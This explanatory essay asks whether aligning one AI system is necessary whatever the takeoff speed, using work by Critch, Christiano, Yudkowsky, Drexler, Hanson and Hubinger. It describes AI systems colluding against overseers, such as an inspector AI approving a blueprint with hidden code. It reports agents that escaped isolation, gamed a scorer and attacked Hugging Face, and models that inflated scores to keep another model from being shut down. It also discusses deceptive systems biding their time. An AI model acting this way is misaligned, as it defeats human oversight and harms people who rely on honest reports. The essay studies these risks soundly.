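# Is aligning a single AI system the first requirement at any takeoff speed?

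## The argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the branch of AI safety research that asks how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Most of its technical work has started from the simplest case, in which one system acts for one person or one organization. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda by two academics in Berkeley and Montréal, observed that work under names such as "AI safety" had dealt primarily with that case. Some critics connect the habit with an old picture of the future, in which a single AI races ahead of everyone else, and they ask why the habit should outlive the picture. Defenders answer that the world needs the work either way. Their argument runs as follows:

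1. A powerful AI system that is not aligned is dangerous.
2. Adding more such systems does not remove the danger.
3. The speed at which AI improves changes the timing of the danger and the number of systems, but it leaves steps 1 and 2 as they were.
4. So people need to be able to align one system in every case, whether AI improves suddenly or gradually.

As it stands, the conclusion does not follow. If the first three steps are true, unaligned powerful systems are dangerous in every case. The conclusion that alignment is needed also requires two premises, that somebody will build powerful systems and that nothing short of alignment would make them safe. Both premises are open to doubt. Critch and Krueger themselves ask why people should not build highly beneficial AI that stays below the dangerous level of power, and engineers might try to confine an unaligned system if they cannot align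 it. The argument is much stronger for a reader who thinks neither alternative will work for long.

"Align one system" is also ambiguous. If one company aligns its own system, its rival's system may still be unaligned, so a single success does little for a world with many systems. The argument makes better sense as the claim that people need a method for aligning a system with whoever it acts for, which others can then copy. Whether they copy it depends partly on the alignment tax, which is the extra time or money needed to build an aligned system instead of an unaligned one, or the resulting loss in performance.

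Step 1 needs a definition of "powerful", and Critch and Krueger offer a demanding one. They call an AI technology prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people then alive could stop or reverse the change, even by unanimous agreement. They expect danger because human life depends on a narrow range of air, water, temperature, radiation and food. Most ways of transforming the planet would push conditions outside that range, so a prepotent technology that nobody had taken care to make safe would probably leave the Earth unfit for people. A system that copied itself and used up resources faster than anyone could respond would be prepotent even if it did not outperform people at everything.

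### Alignment and the principal

The definition of alignment that best suits the argument comes from the researcher Paul Christiano, who also defends the argument. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he called an AI aligned with its operator when it "is trying to do" what the operator wants it to do. If an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges, Christiano counts the AI as aligned because it was trying to get what the operator wanted. His definition concerns motive, not knowledge or skill, so an aligned system can still misread an instruction or overlook a side effect. It can even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, so aligning one system does not guarantee that its successors will be aligned.

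In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano illustrated the opposite case with the stock example of an AI that wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants to flourish. Most real cases would presumably lie somewhere in between, since alignment comes in degrees. For example, a shopping assistant that follows its owner's wishes but nudges some purchases towards its maker's brands is less aligned with the owner than one without that bias.

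Christiano concedes that the definition is extremely imprecise. Nobody has a settled way to tell what an AI system is trying to do. What its training rewarded isn't a reliable guide, because evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans don't try to maximize it.

Other authors define alignment more broadly, which affects the argument. Critch and Krueger describe it as the problem of ensuring that a system behaves well by the values of another entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. If the entity is humanity, a war that two states fight with perfectly obedient AI systems counts as a failure of alignment, and the claim that everyone needs alignment is close to true by definition. In Christiano's narrower sense, the same war could happen with every system aligned, so the claim is open to substantive dispute. The narrower sense is the relevant one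 for single-system alignment.

The principal, which Christiano calls the "operator", is the person or organization on whose behalf a system acts. If an AI answers a woman's letters for her, she is its principal. It is harder to say when an organization counts as one principal. Critch and Krueger treat an institution as a single stakeholder if it is unified and organized enough that one could model it, from the AI system's perspective, as one human, but they leave open when a real institution meets this condition. A hospital whose managers and surgeons want opposite things from the same scheduling system probably doesn't, so the system would have two principals.

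### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoff speeds into three ranges, which the research group AI Impacts says seem to match common usage. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarizes his chapter on takeoff speed.

| Takeoff | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Example |
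|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | AI matches today's engineers, and far surpasses their grandchildren |
| Moderate | Months or years | AI matches human experts when a president takes office, and far surpasses them by the next election |
| Fast | Minutes to days | AI matches human experts on Monday, and far surpasses them by Thursday |

Behind the ranges Bostrom has a simple model:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

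Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort. Past a point that Bostrom calls crossover, most of it comes from the system itself. If the effort then grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises quickly enough, growth slows down even as the effort increases. The equation has no term for the system's goals, which is roughly the thought behind step 3. A longer takeoff gives people more time to prepare, but it doesn't by itself make the system aligned.

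People mean different things by "slow" takeoff. AI Impacts also records Christiano's definition, on which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output might double over four years, and AI might then need only six months to go from human level to superintelligence, which is slow for Christiano but moderate for Bostrom. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* makes the related complaint that progress can be smooth, with no sudden jump, and still be over quickly. It leans towards "long duration" and "short duration" as replacements.

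### One system or many

In a unipolar world, a single AI system or its owner dominates. For example, one company's AI might run the major industries, with no government able to overrule it. In a multipolar world, several systems of comparable power coexist, as they would if three governments and two companies each had one and none could subdue the rest. Unipolarity resembles an older idea, the singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The essay *utopia in the fog* points out that a singleton could also be a global governing body, or even a shared moral code with the right properties, so a world with many AI systems might still have a singleton over them.

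Takeoff speed and the number of leading actors can vary separately, though people often pair a fast takeoff with a unipolar world and a slow one with a multipolar world. Several laboratories might leap ahead in the same week by running the same published algorithm, and one state might take thirty years to draw ahead and then never lose its lead. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch combines the two distinctions in a table and tells stories of human extinction for both the slow and the fast multipolar cases.

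So far, only the number of AI systems has varied. Critch and Krueger also vary the number of people, or "stakeholders", who hand tasks over to AI, which gives a grid with four cells. They label each cell with the number of humans first and the number of AI systems second.

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One principal** | Single/single: a pensioner whose assistant pays the bills | Single/multi: a shipping firm with separate systems for routes, fuel and customs |
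| **Several principals** | Multi/single: three countries that share one system to divide a river's water | Multi/multi: the same countries, each with its own system, bargaining over the river |

Single-system alignment belongs in the top left cell. The boundaries between cells are less clear than they look in a table, because Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units. A thousand copies of a model that answer one firm's customers could therefore count as one system or as a thousand, and they accept that both ways of counting may be useful.

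They also doubt that anyone will stay in the top left cell for long. Once somebody can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want to own it or share control of it. Its creators may disagree over how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never settled the question. They will have a financial reason to sell copies of it, and other research groups, seeing what it can do, will try to build their own. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis, and it partly supports both sides of the dispute. The process begins with a working method for one principal and one system, and Critch and Krueger expect research on that case to help with the other three. But the thesis also implies that the harder cases will follow soon after the first, perhaps before anyone has prepared for them.

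### Four readings of "prerequisite"

A natural way to put step 4 is to call single-system alignment a prerequisite. That word can stand for at least four claims:

- *Necessary*: there is no good outcome without it.
- *First in time*: people should solve it before they turn to the other problems.
- *Sufficient*: once people have solved it, a good outcome follows without separate work on the other problems.
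- *Best use of the next researcher*: one more person does more good by working on it than by working on anything else.

"Good outcome" needs a minimum standard, and the least controversial one is human survival, which Critch and Krueger adopt. A higher standard, such as people keeping a real say in how the world runs, makes it harder for any condition to be *sufficient* for a good outcome.

Road safety shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Working brakes are necessary for safe roads, since roads full of cars that cannot stop are not safe. They are not sufficient, because two cars with perfect brakes can still collide at a blind junction where neither driver knows who should give way. They do not have to come first in time, because a town can settle the right of way while mechanics are still working on the brakes. And if forty engineers already work on brakes and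 none work on junctions, the next one will probably save more lives by working on junctions, even though brakes are necessary.

Banning cars, by contrast, would be sufficient to end collisions between them, but not necessary. The town might do well to trim the hedges at the corners first because that takes one afternoon, though the roads could become safe without this. Installing a speed camera might be the best use of the next engineer's time, even in a town that could have managed without one.

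Steps 1 to 3, with the two additions the argument needs, support the claim that aligning a single AI system is *necessary* for a good outcome. They don't cover what order people should work in, what else a good outcome requires, or how many researchers already work on each problem. Someone could therefore accept every step and still advise a new student to study arms control.

### Who defends the argument and who disputes it

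Christiano gave a short version of the argument in 2017, in reply to *utopia in the fog*, although he did not himself expect a single superintelligence to dominate. *Utopia in the fog* had criticized researchers for neglecting arms races, economic competition and other problems that arise among many agents, and had called these problems "more deserving of additional effort at the margin". This denies that aligning a single system is the *best use of the next researcher*. The essay mostly does not dispute that such work is *necessary*, and it accepts that alignment work would help people build the right agents for a world with many of them.

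Critch and Krueger focus on whether aligning a single system is *sufficient*. They describe an optimistic view, that people with well-behaved individual systems will coordinate their use by non-technical means, and a pessimistic view, that people will struggle to do so unless researchers have prepared technical solutions in advance. They decline to predict which is right. They recommend that researchers think through the multi/multi case in technical detail before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. This is hard to reconcile with *first in time* if that means leaving the other cases until later. They take no side on *best use of the next researcher*, and their preface disclaims any ranking of research directions.

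Critch is blunter in his essay on multipolar failure, which describes a "production web" of competing automated companies that gradually pushes people aside. He thinks aligning or shutting down individual systems will not be enough to prevent this, whether takeoff is slow or fast. So he too disputes that alignment is sufficient, but he sees giving AI systems the right preferences and easing the competition between them as complementary, and calls both "arguably necessary".

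*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* takes the doubt further. Its author expects researchers to succeed in aligning AI with the intentions of individual people, and for that reason hesitates to keep helping them. After a discussion with readers, the author concluded that humanity could probably survive a handful of superintelligent systems under a few governments, but the suggestions for coping with more did not seem workable. If that is right, it matters how widely an alignment method spreads, as well as whether it works. For this author, both *sufficient* and *best use of the next researcher* are in doubt.

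## Why several unaligned systems may be no safer than one

Step 2 of the argument is that adding more unaligned systems does not remove the danger of one. Many people at first think that several powerful AI systems might restrain each other, even if none of them were aligned, in the way that human institutions do. Companies hire outside auditors, and most constitutions divide power among several bodies, because people who cannot fully trust anyone can still have some people watch others.

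Step 2 could mean that a world with several unaligned systems is still dangerous, or, more strongly, that it is at least as dangerous as a world with one. The argument for single-system alignment requires only the weaker claim, since people would still want an alignment method if having five systems instead of one halved the risk. But the size of the reduction matters to anyone choosing between work on alignment and work on keeping several systems in balance. And if several unaligned systems could reliably keep each other from causing harm, even the weaker claim would be false.

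### Collusion

Several AI systems would act much like one if they colluded, meaning that they cooperated against the interests of the people they are supposed to serve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects any group of sufficiently capable systems to do this. He imagines twenty superintelligent systems with different goals sharing the world with humanity. All twenty can do better by making a deal than by fighting, and they can predict each other's behaviour by reasoning about each other's code. Humans can't do that reliably, so they can't tell which of the systems' promises to believe and can't join the deal. Yudkowsky thinks the natural outcome is that the twenty cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

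Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to using one AI to check another's work. Suppose engineers ask one system to design microscopic machines and a second to inspect the designs. The designer's secret goal is to fill the universe with staples, and the inspector's is to fill it with paperclips. The designer could commit itself to sharing half the universe with any inspector that approves its designs. If the inspector can verify the commitment, it gains more by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in the blueprint, written so that a clever enough inspector can see that the new system will divide the universe between the two of them. The inspector approves the blueprint, and the engineers don't see the hidden code.

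Two systems can have reason to cooperate against humanity even if their goals differ. Suppose each values controlling the future at 1 and any other outcome, including its own destruction, at 0. A war that destroys both is worth 0 to each. If they push humanity aside and toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so both prefer the coin toss. They lose this preference only if their goals are exact opposites, so that each values the other's victory at −1. The coin toss is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as mutual destruction. Yudkowsky accepts that two exactly opposed systems might have a reason to betray each other, but doubts that anyone can build such a pair, because developers cannot specify a system's goals nearly that precisely.

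A coalition of this kind may break up once either member is strong enough to turn on the other, but people could already have lost control by then. A better objection is that, by the same numbers, humanity could make a deal with one of the systems against the other. Yudkowsky answers that people would need to understand a system's reasoning well enough to trust its promises. If they understood it that well, they could bargain with a single system and would not need a second one to keep it in check.

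Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent AI systems from colluding. He also doubts that highly capable AI has to consist of agents with their own goals. But his argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* treats every system as a possible conspirator. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier, six opposite conditions that make it harder, and ordinary design choices that would create the second set.

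| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Ask several different systems for competing answers |
| A plot works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins the plot | Employ many critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Give proposers and critics opposing objectives |
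| Any system can contact any other | Information flows through a few limited channels | Connect components only where the task requires it |
| Repeated dealings, with visible actions | Single decisions that others can barely observe | Use fixed models that keep no memory of earlier problems |
| Everyone knows these circumstances | Systems don't know them | Train each system only on what its task requires |

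Engineers have other reasons to choose the designs in the last column, such as getting better answers and avoiding tangled software, so Drexler expects the precautions to be practical. He has in mind an organization in which nobody has to trust any single component. Some systems compete to propose plans and others compete to find faults in them. People choose a plan, specialized systems carry it out in small steps, and other systems monitor the work and report back.

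The second row of the table probably matters most. Suppose, as an illustration, that each of twenty systems has a 5% chance of exposing a plot, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty stay silent is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With a hundred systems, it is below 1%. But if the systems are copies that reason alike, they will probably all talk or all stay silent, so the chance of silence stays at about 95% however many there are.

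Dictators use a similar method. They set up several security agencies that watch each other, so that an officer who wants to join a coup has to worry that a colleague will report him first. This can work even if nobody likes the dictator, though dictators still fall to coups fairly often. Analysts of these regimes often find that the same measures make the army less effective, and AI systems that spend time checking each other would presumably get less done too.

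In an online discussion, Yudkowsky told Drexler that there is "a certain hubris" in thinking you can arrange for twenty entities much smarter than you to betray each other when all of them can do better by cooperating. He added that they may well think of something you did not. Drexler replied that rejecting a promising approach takes something close to a theorem, and that a general appeal to smart entities is not one. Yudkowsky didn't claim to have a proof. He agreed that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would include a traitor, but said the question was which systems developers could produce with present training methods.

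Yudkowsky also conceded that developers might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but objected that weak systems would not stop somebody else from building a stronger one six months later. Drexler thinks they could help a great deal. Systems that excel at limited tasks in engineering, planning and simulated attack could help people build strong physical defences before a stronger system arrived, which would limit the effect of whatever that system planned. Yudkowsky also sees a danger in using a system to catch others lying, because it has to reason about minds and deception. He would rather have one system that reasons only about a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to reason about anything else.

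So the dispute is more about timing than about whether collusion is possible. Drexler's proposal depends on a period in which AI systems can build the defences but cannot yet see through the arrangements that keep them apart. Neither man has shown whether there would be such a period or how long it would last.

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about whether separate AI agents stay independent in practice. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had given a large number of AI agents hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of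 the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the exercises, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. The attack seems to have grown out of their attempts to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents risked their own scores on experiments to gather information for the others.

Several of Drexler's conditions bear on this case. The agents were numerous, which ought to have made collusion harder, but the plan did not need all of them. About 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack, some perhaps because their runs had already ended. OpenAI had intended to limit communication, but the limits failed. The agents also had much the same goal, a passing score from the same scorer. The incident therefore doesn't refute Drexler, who would not have expected a group like this to be safe. It does show that a rule keeping systems apart is only as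 effective as its enforcement, and that present-day agents can organize themselves on a large scale without being told to.

The incident does not show whether systems from rival developers would do the same. The agents ran on more than one model, but all of them belonged to OpenAI and worked on its infrastructure. A rival company's system would not have had such a shared channel by default, and its owner might have benefited from exposing the plot. But nothing in the incident suggests that such systems would refuse to cooperate if they had a channel and a common aim. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and described those agents as often unreliable, so the finer details are less certain than the overall picture.

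There is a little evidence about models from different developers. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) describes second-hand an experiment on seven models from six companies. Each model received a task whose completion would lead to the shutdown of another AI model. Without being told to, the models acted to protect the other one, for example by inflating its evaluation scores. They did this less often, but still sometimes, when their earlier dealings with the other model had all been hostile. The researchers described only behaviour and made no claim about motives. Because models from competing companies showed a similar tendency, there is reason to doubt that different makers guarantee different loyalties. But inflating a score in a staged test is very different from planning together against people.

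### Rivalry that harms bystanders

Even if the systems do not cooperate, people might still suffer, because rivals can do great damage to whoever is caught between them. In the Spanish conquest of Mexico, for example, Spanish factions fought each other and the Spaniards still won. They had help from native allies who outnumbered them by about a hundred to one, in a country whose people outnumbered them by at least a thousand to one. Some people in Mexico called for everyone to unite against the Spaniards, but they were a minority.

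The equivalent story about AI might involve the United States and China, each with an unaligned system. Each system tells its own side that the foreign system is worse. Many people distrust their own system but obey it because they fear the other one more. The systems fight each other through the two countries, gaining more control over people as technology advances, until one system or alliance wins. Each population makes a reasonable choice between two bad options, but together those choices give the AI systems control.

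The comparison is weak in some places. The Spaniards met a society that had had no contact with their weapons or diseases, and smallpox killed a large part of the population, which unity would not have prevented. AI systems will depend on people for electricity and hardware for some time, and governments can watch each other's projects. Defenders of the comparison point out that the British took over India after more than a century of trade and contact, so familiarity is not always enough protection. But both examples are conquests that succeeded, and plenty of small invading forces must have failed and been forgotten. The examples show that rivalry among the powerful doesn't rule out disaster for everyone else, but not how likely it is.

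Unaligned systems can also harm people without trying to rule them. If two such systems compete for energy, and each expects to lose if it falls behind, both are under pressure to take a region's land and water from the people who live there. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on whether to expect one superintelligence or several, warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of long and fruitless wars between AI systems, even if many of the systems were on humanity's side. They still think a multipolar world is probably safer than a unipolar one, but say this depends on how likely persistent conflict is, which they do not claim to know.

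Rival systems might negotiate instead of fighting, since war would use up resources they all want, and very capable systems might be good at it. But whatever lets them settle their differences peacefully would also help them collude. Relying on unaligned systems to protect people from one another's actions therefore requires the systems to distrust each other enough not to conspire, yet get along well enough not to fight destructively. Human societies manage something like this among strangers, mostly through law.

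### Law in place of alignment

The economist Robin Hanson defends this solution in *Prefer Law To Values*. If you had to move to another country, he writes, you would want one where you could earn a living, buy good things cheaply, and not fear for your life or property. You would not look for a nation of weak and stupid people, or study surveys of its citizens' values. He thinks people should judge future robots in the same way. While robots are roughly as capable as humans, people should want them to be able and law-abiding, because such robots make good partners. Later, when robots are vastly more capable, humans will, in his view, resemble people who have retired abroad. They will have few skills to sell, but they can live well on their savings if their neighbours respect property rights.

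In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that humans developed trade, contracts, law and treaties to live in peace with people who look, talk and act differently. These methods require the parties to be similar enough to use them, but not to share values. If he is right, step 2 is too pessimistic. A world of many unaligned systems could be fairly safe for humans as long as the systems settled disputes by law and the same law covered humans.

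One of Hanson's readers raised what is probably the most awkward problem. If engineers can build robots that value obeying the law, they can presumably give them other good values too, so they have already solved much of the alignment problem. To avoid this, Hanson has to rely on incentives, so that robots keep the law because they would lose more than they gain by breaking it, whatever they want. That is plausible while the robots need each other's cooperation and none of them can defy the rest. Another reader pointed out that for most of history, elites with a small advantage have used it to cheat and oppress everyone else. On this view, law protects the weak only when it can also prevent anyone from gathering too much power. That is much easier with many competing systems than with one, so having several systems does add some safety.

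But many competing systems could keep the law among themselves without extending it to people. European settlers often respected each other's land titles while they took land from the native population. Hanson's most important condition is that the same law covers everyone, and Yudkowsky's twenty systems would break it because they can gain by excluding humans, who can't hold them to a bargain. Perhaps the best reason to hope Hanson is right is that a system that helps rob humans has reason to wonder whether it will be next.

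Another objection is that law would be a poor substitute for alignment. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, agrees that law matters more than shared tastes, since it makes no difference to you whether your neighbour prefers croquet. But it argues that an AI could want you, in particular, to be happy, and that trade with an indifferent economy is worth much less than an economy that wants above all to please you. This is a good reason to prefer alignment if people can get it, but it doesn't show that law would fail to keep them alive, which is the question that step 2 raises.

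Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib have also proposed giving AI systems legal rights, including rights to own property and make contracts, so that even unaligned systems would have a reason to keep the peace. A system with no rights has little to lose by rebelling and may expect people to switch it off as soon as they suspect its goals, which gives each side a reason to strike first. If the system can own property and enforce contracts, both sides can gain from many small trades over time, and an attack would put future trades at risk.

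Human checks and balances are a weak model for AI systems because they rely on the limits of individual humans. One person can't become powerful without recruiting others, who can notice and refuse. An AI system could copy itself, coordinate the copies and improve its own abilities, so the other parties would have to detect and stop every such attempt. Supporters of giving AI systems legal rights reply that the copies need hardware that somebody has to pay for, compete with the original for the same work, and may come to disagree with it. These obstacles would slow a system down at first, when people still own most of the hardware. They would matter much less to a system that could build its own power supply and machines, so legal rights look more useful during a transition than as a permanent replacement for alignment.

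### When some of the systems are aligned

The scenario so far has included no system on humanity's side, but in practice some might be. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein base their case for a multipolar world on this possibility. In their example, each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats the rest, there is a 10% chance that it shares those values. If a large population of systems survives, about 10% of them will. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer the second outcome, which guarantees humanity a minority of advocates.

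Whether several systems are safer than one depends on how many must be aligned to protect people. If each of twenty systems has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If one aligned system is enough, this is far better than the 10% chance with a single system. If people need a majority, their chance falls to less than one in a million. As the number of systems grows, the aligned share tends toward a tenth, so the outcome depends more on whether a tenth of the power is enough. Nobody knows whether it would be, and the answer would depend on things like whether attacking is easier than defending and how many of the unaligned systems are merely indifferent to people.

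Humans might make up for a shortage of aligned systems by joining a coalition. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity to a small state, which can have influence in an alliance of larger ones. But small states usually contribute something, such as a harbour or a vote. In the early years humans would have a good deal to contribute, including control of power stations and the authority to approve or forbid things, but they would have less as the systems learned to do without them. Yudkowsky objects that people can't judge the promises of a superintelligence. Aligned systems could help by judging those promises for them, but only if people already knew which systems were aligned, which brings back the original problem.

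Even partly aligned systems might do some good together. Suppose one system wants to preserve humans but remove their capacity for pleasure, and another wants to preserve them but increase that capacity. A natural compromise is to preserve humans and leave their capacity for pleasure alone, which is better for people than what either system wanted. If each system has different errors, bargaining tends to cancel the errors and keep what the systems have in common. A coalition of partly aligned systems might also defeat a coalition of unaligned ones, whose members would have less reason to trust each other.

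A compromise among several unaligned systems might not include human survival. Twenty systems with a slight regard for human values might still kill everyone and then build a future that humans would have liked a little better than the alternative. The systems may also share errors. People who judge AI outputs during training make systematic mistakes, such as rewarding a confident answer over a correct one. Systems that learn from these judgments will tend to pick up the same mistakes, and bargaining can't cancel errors they all share.

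### Correlated failure

Correlated failure occurs when several systems fail in the same way because they share methods, data or origins. An example with invented numbers shows how much difference it makes. Suppose five systems each have a 50% chance of being misaligned. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five are misaligned is 0.5^5, or about 3%, and the chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%.

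Now suppose that 60% of the time a shared cause, such as a flaw in a training method that every developer uses, decides the fate of all five systems together. The rest of the time their fates are independent. The chance that all five are misaligned becomes

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5^5 ≈ 31%

and the chance that at least one is misaligned becomes

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5^5) ≈ 69%.

| | One system | Five independent systems | Five systems with a shared cause 60% of the time |
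|---|---|---|---|
| All are misaligned | 50% | 3% | 31% |
| At least one is misaligned | 50% | 97% | 69% |

If one aligned system is enough to protect people, the first row gives the chance of disaster. Five independent systems are then much safer than one, and the shared cause destroys more than half of the benefit. If one misaligned system is enough to do the harm, by releasing an engineered disease for instance, the second row gives the chance of disaster. Five independent systems are then nearly twice as dangerous as one, and the shared cause actually makes them less dangerous. If people need a majority of the five to be aligned, their chance is 50% in every column, and the number of systems makes no difference. (This last result depends on the 50% starting point. With a 10% chance of alignment, a majority of five would be much harder to get than a single aligned system.)

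So several systems are safer than one if defence is easy and their failures are independent, but less safe if attack is easy. Anyone confident in the strong reading of step 2 needs to believe either that failures are closely linked or that a few bad systems can overwhelm the good ones.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a similar calculation about alignment techniques. If a developer protects a system with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If all ten fail under exactly the same conditions, the chance is 10%, the same as with one safeguard. They compared seven leading techniques and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failure modes. For example, several depend on somebody being willing to pay the alignment tax. Dung and Mai studied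 safeguards on a single system, but their result also matters for several systems, because developers who use the same few techniques will tend to get the same failures.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger expects a very strong correlation in whether AI systems are aligned. His *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* argues that many features of a takeoff matter more than its speed and continuity, including how similar the deployed systems are to each other. Training a powerful system costs far more than running one, so he expects its owner to deploy many copies. Most other organizations will find it cheaper to buy access than to train their own. Those that do train their own, such as governments that don't want to depend on a foreign system, will copy a method that has already worked, because a failed attempt is so expensive. Developers will also use the first systems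 to build their successors, which will probably inherit their faults. He expects the leading systems to be well ahead by the time less careful groups can afford to build something equivalent to the first ones.

If all this is right, AI systems will probably be either nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned. If they were misaligned, people would have no aligned minority to ally with. The first powerful system would matter about as much as in a unipolar world, even if improvement were slow and a dozen organizations were building AI. That would make Hubinger's essay the best available support for the strong reading of step 2.

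Contrary to part of his forecast, the cost of training has not yet reduced the field to one supplier and its customers. At least six companies have trained leading models of their own, as the experiment on shutting down other models shows. His expectation that competitors would use similar methods has held up better. Dung and Mai note that all of today's leading general-purpose systems follow the same deep-learning approach, and that training on human judgments has become standard for many of them. This situation, with separate companies using largely the same methods, is fairly close to the middle case in the example above.

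A commenter on *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* objected that anyone calling AI systems "homogeneous" needs to say in what respect. He expected systems to share algorithms but differ in the data developers use for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a particular job. If alignment depends on fine-tuning, a system for drafting contracts and one for running a warehouse could have different faults despite their common origin. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mainly determines which task it does, while its deeper aims, good or bad, would come from the general training that all its versions share. This disagreement is empirical, and the answer may change as models become more capable.

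The critic also doubted that similar systems would find it easy to cooperate. Humans are very similar and still often fail to strike bargains. Even identical systems can come into conflict if each one's goals refer to itself, just as identical twins may both want the last slice of cake. Hubinger agreed that some systems would have goals of this kind, particularly if they served different users, but he expected AI systems to be much more alike than humans are. He also thought that bargaining between aligned and misaligned systems was the most dangerous kind, and that it would hardly ever happen in a homogeneous world.

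People also disagree about how much warning there would be. Hubinger argued that if many deceptive systems share the same goals, none of them needs to act early for fear that a rival with different goals will replace it. They can wait for the best moment and act together, and the first sign of trouble might be one that nobody can recover from. Another participant made a similar argument that doesn't assume a sudden jump in ability. If systems become good at deceiving people and judging whether they could win before they become good at winning, their first attempt will tend to succeed.

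The critic thought this was too pessimistic, because AI systems could gain from deception long before any of them could seize a country. A system might, for example, trick the head of a company into handing over the company's money. People often lie for modest gains, and he saw no reason to expect AI systems to wait until they could take everything. The Hugging Face incident fits his expectation better than Hubinger's, since a large group of agents broke the rules together and people found out. But those agents were trying to get a passing score, and a system that wanted lasting power would have had more reason to wait.

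To make failures less correlated, Dung and Mai recommend giving priority to techniques that fail under unusual conditions, even if those techniques are individually less reliable than the standard ones. This is good advice in almost any case for several safeguards on one system, because the system is safe if any one of them holds. With several separate systems, using a quite different method for each would make it much more likely that at least one turns out well, but also that at least one turns out badly. Whether that is desirable depends on how easily one good system can stop a bad one.

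## What takeoff speed changes and what it does not

According to step 3 of the argument, takeoff speed changes when the danger arrives and how many systems there are, but does not change steps 1 and 2. Read literally, this is nearly trivial. If a powerful unaligned system is dangerous, it is dangerous whether engineers took a week or ten years to build it. But speed also affects what people can do about the danger and how capable a system must be to count as powerful.

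Critch and Krueger call a technology prepotent only if nobody alive at the time could stop it, so the same system might be prepotent in one world but not in another. An AI that could have broken into every bank in 2018 might achieve little in a world that had spent five years using slightly weaker AI to repair bank software. Christiano similarly thinks that even an AI one step short of full generality would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in 2018, but he expects weaker systems to have transformed the world by the time such an AI appears.

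The usual picture of what each speed implies looks roughly like this, though several of the entries are open to dispute.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and repairing mistakes | Researchers prepare without trials on near-human systems, and may get one attempt | Weaker systems reveal some faults early, and people can try out repairs |
| Comparable systems | Probably one or a few | Probably several, from different developers |
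| Institutions | Little warning, so the leading project decides most things | Years in which governments and companies can act |
| Useful research | Theory that doesn't depend on today's designs | Experiments on existing models, help from AI systems, and policy |

### Finding and repairing mistakes

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that a slow takeoff lets people test systems slightly below human ability and see how they respond. In a fast takeoff, they have to work out all the theory without such tests and load it into the first powerful system as soon as it exists. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that developers will probably need each generation of models to help make the next one safe, as they might use GPT-5 to align GPT-6. This is easier if the generations are close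 together in ability, so smooth progress would help even if it were quick.

The value of the extra attempts depends on whether failures are visible. Suppose each attempt to align a system has a 30% chance of success. Five independent attempts raise the chance to 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, provided that developers notice every failure and survive it. Now suppose that half of all failures go unnoticed until it is too late. Each attempt then has a 30% chance of success, a 35% chance of a visible failure that allows another try, and a 35% chance of a hidden failure that does not. The overall chance of success is about 46% with five attempts and still about 46% with a hundred.

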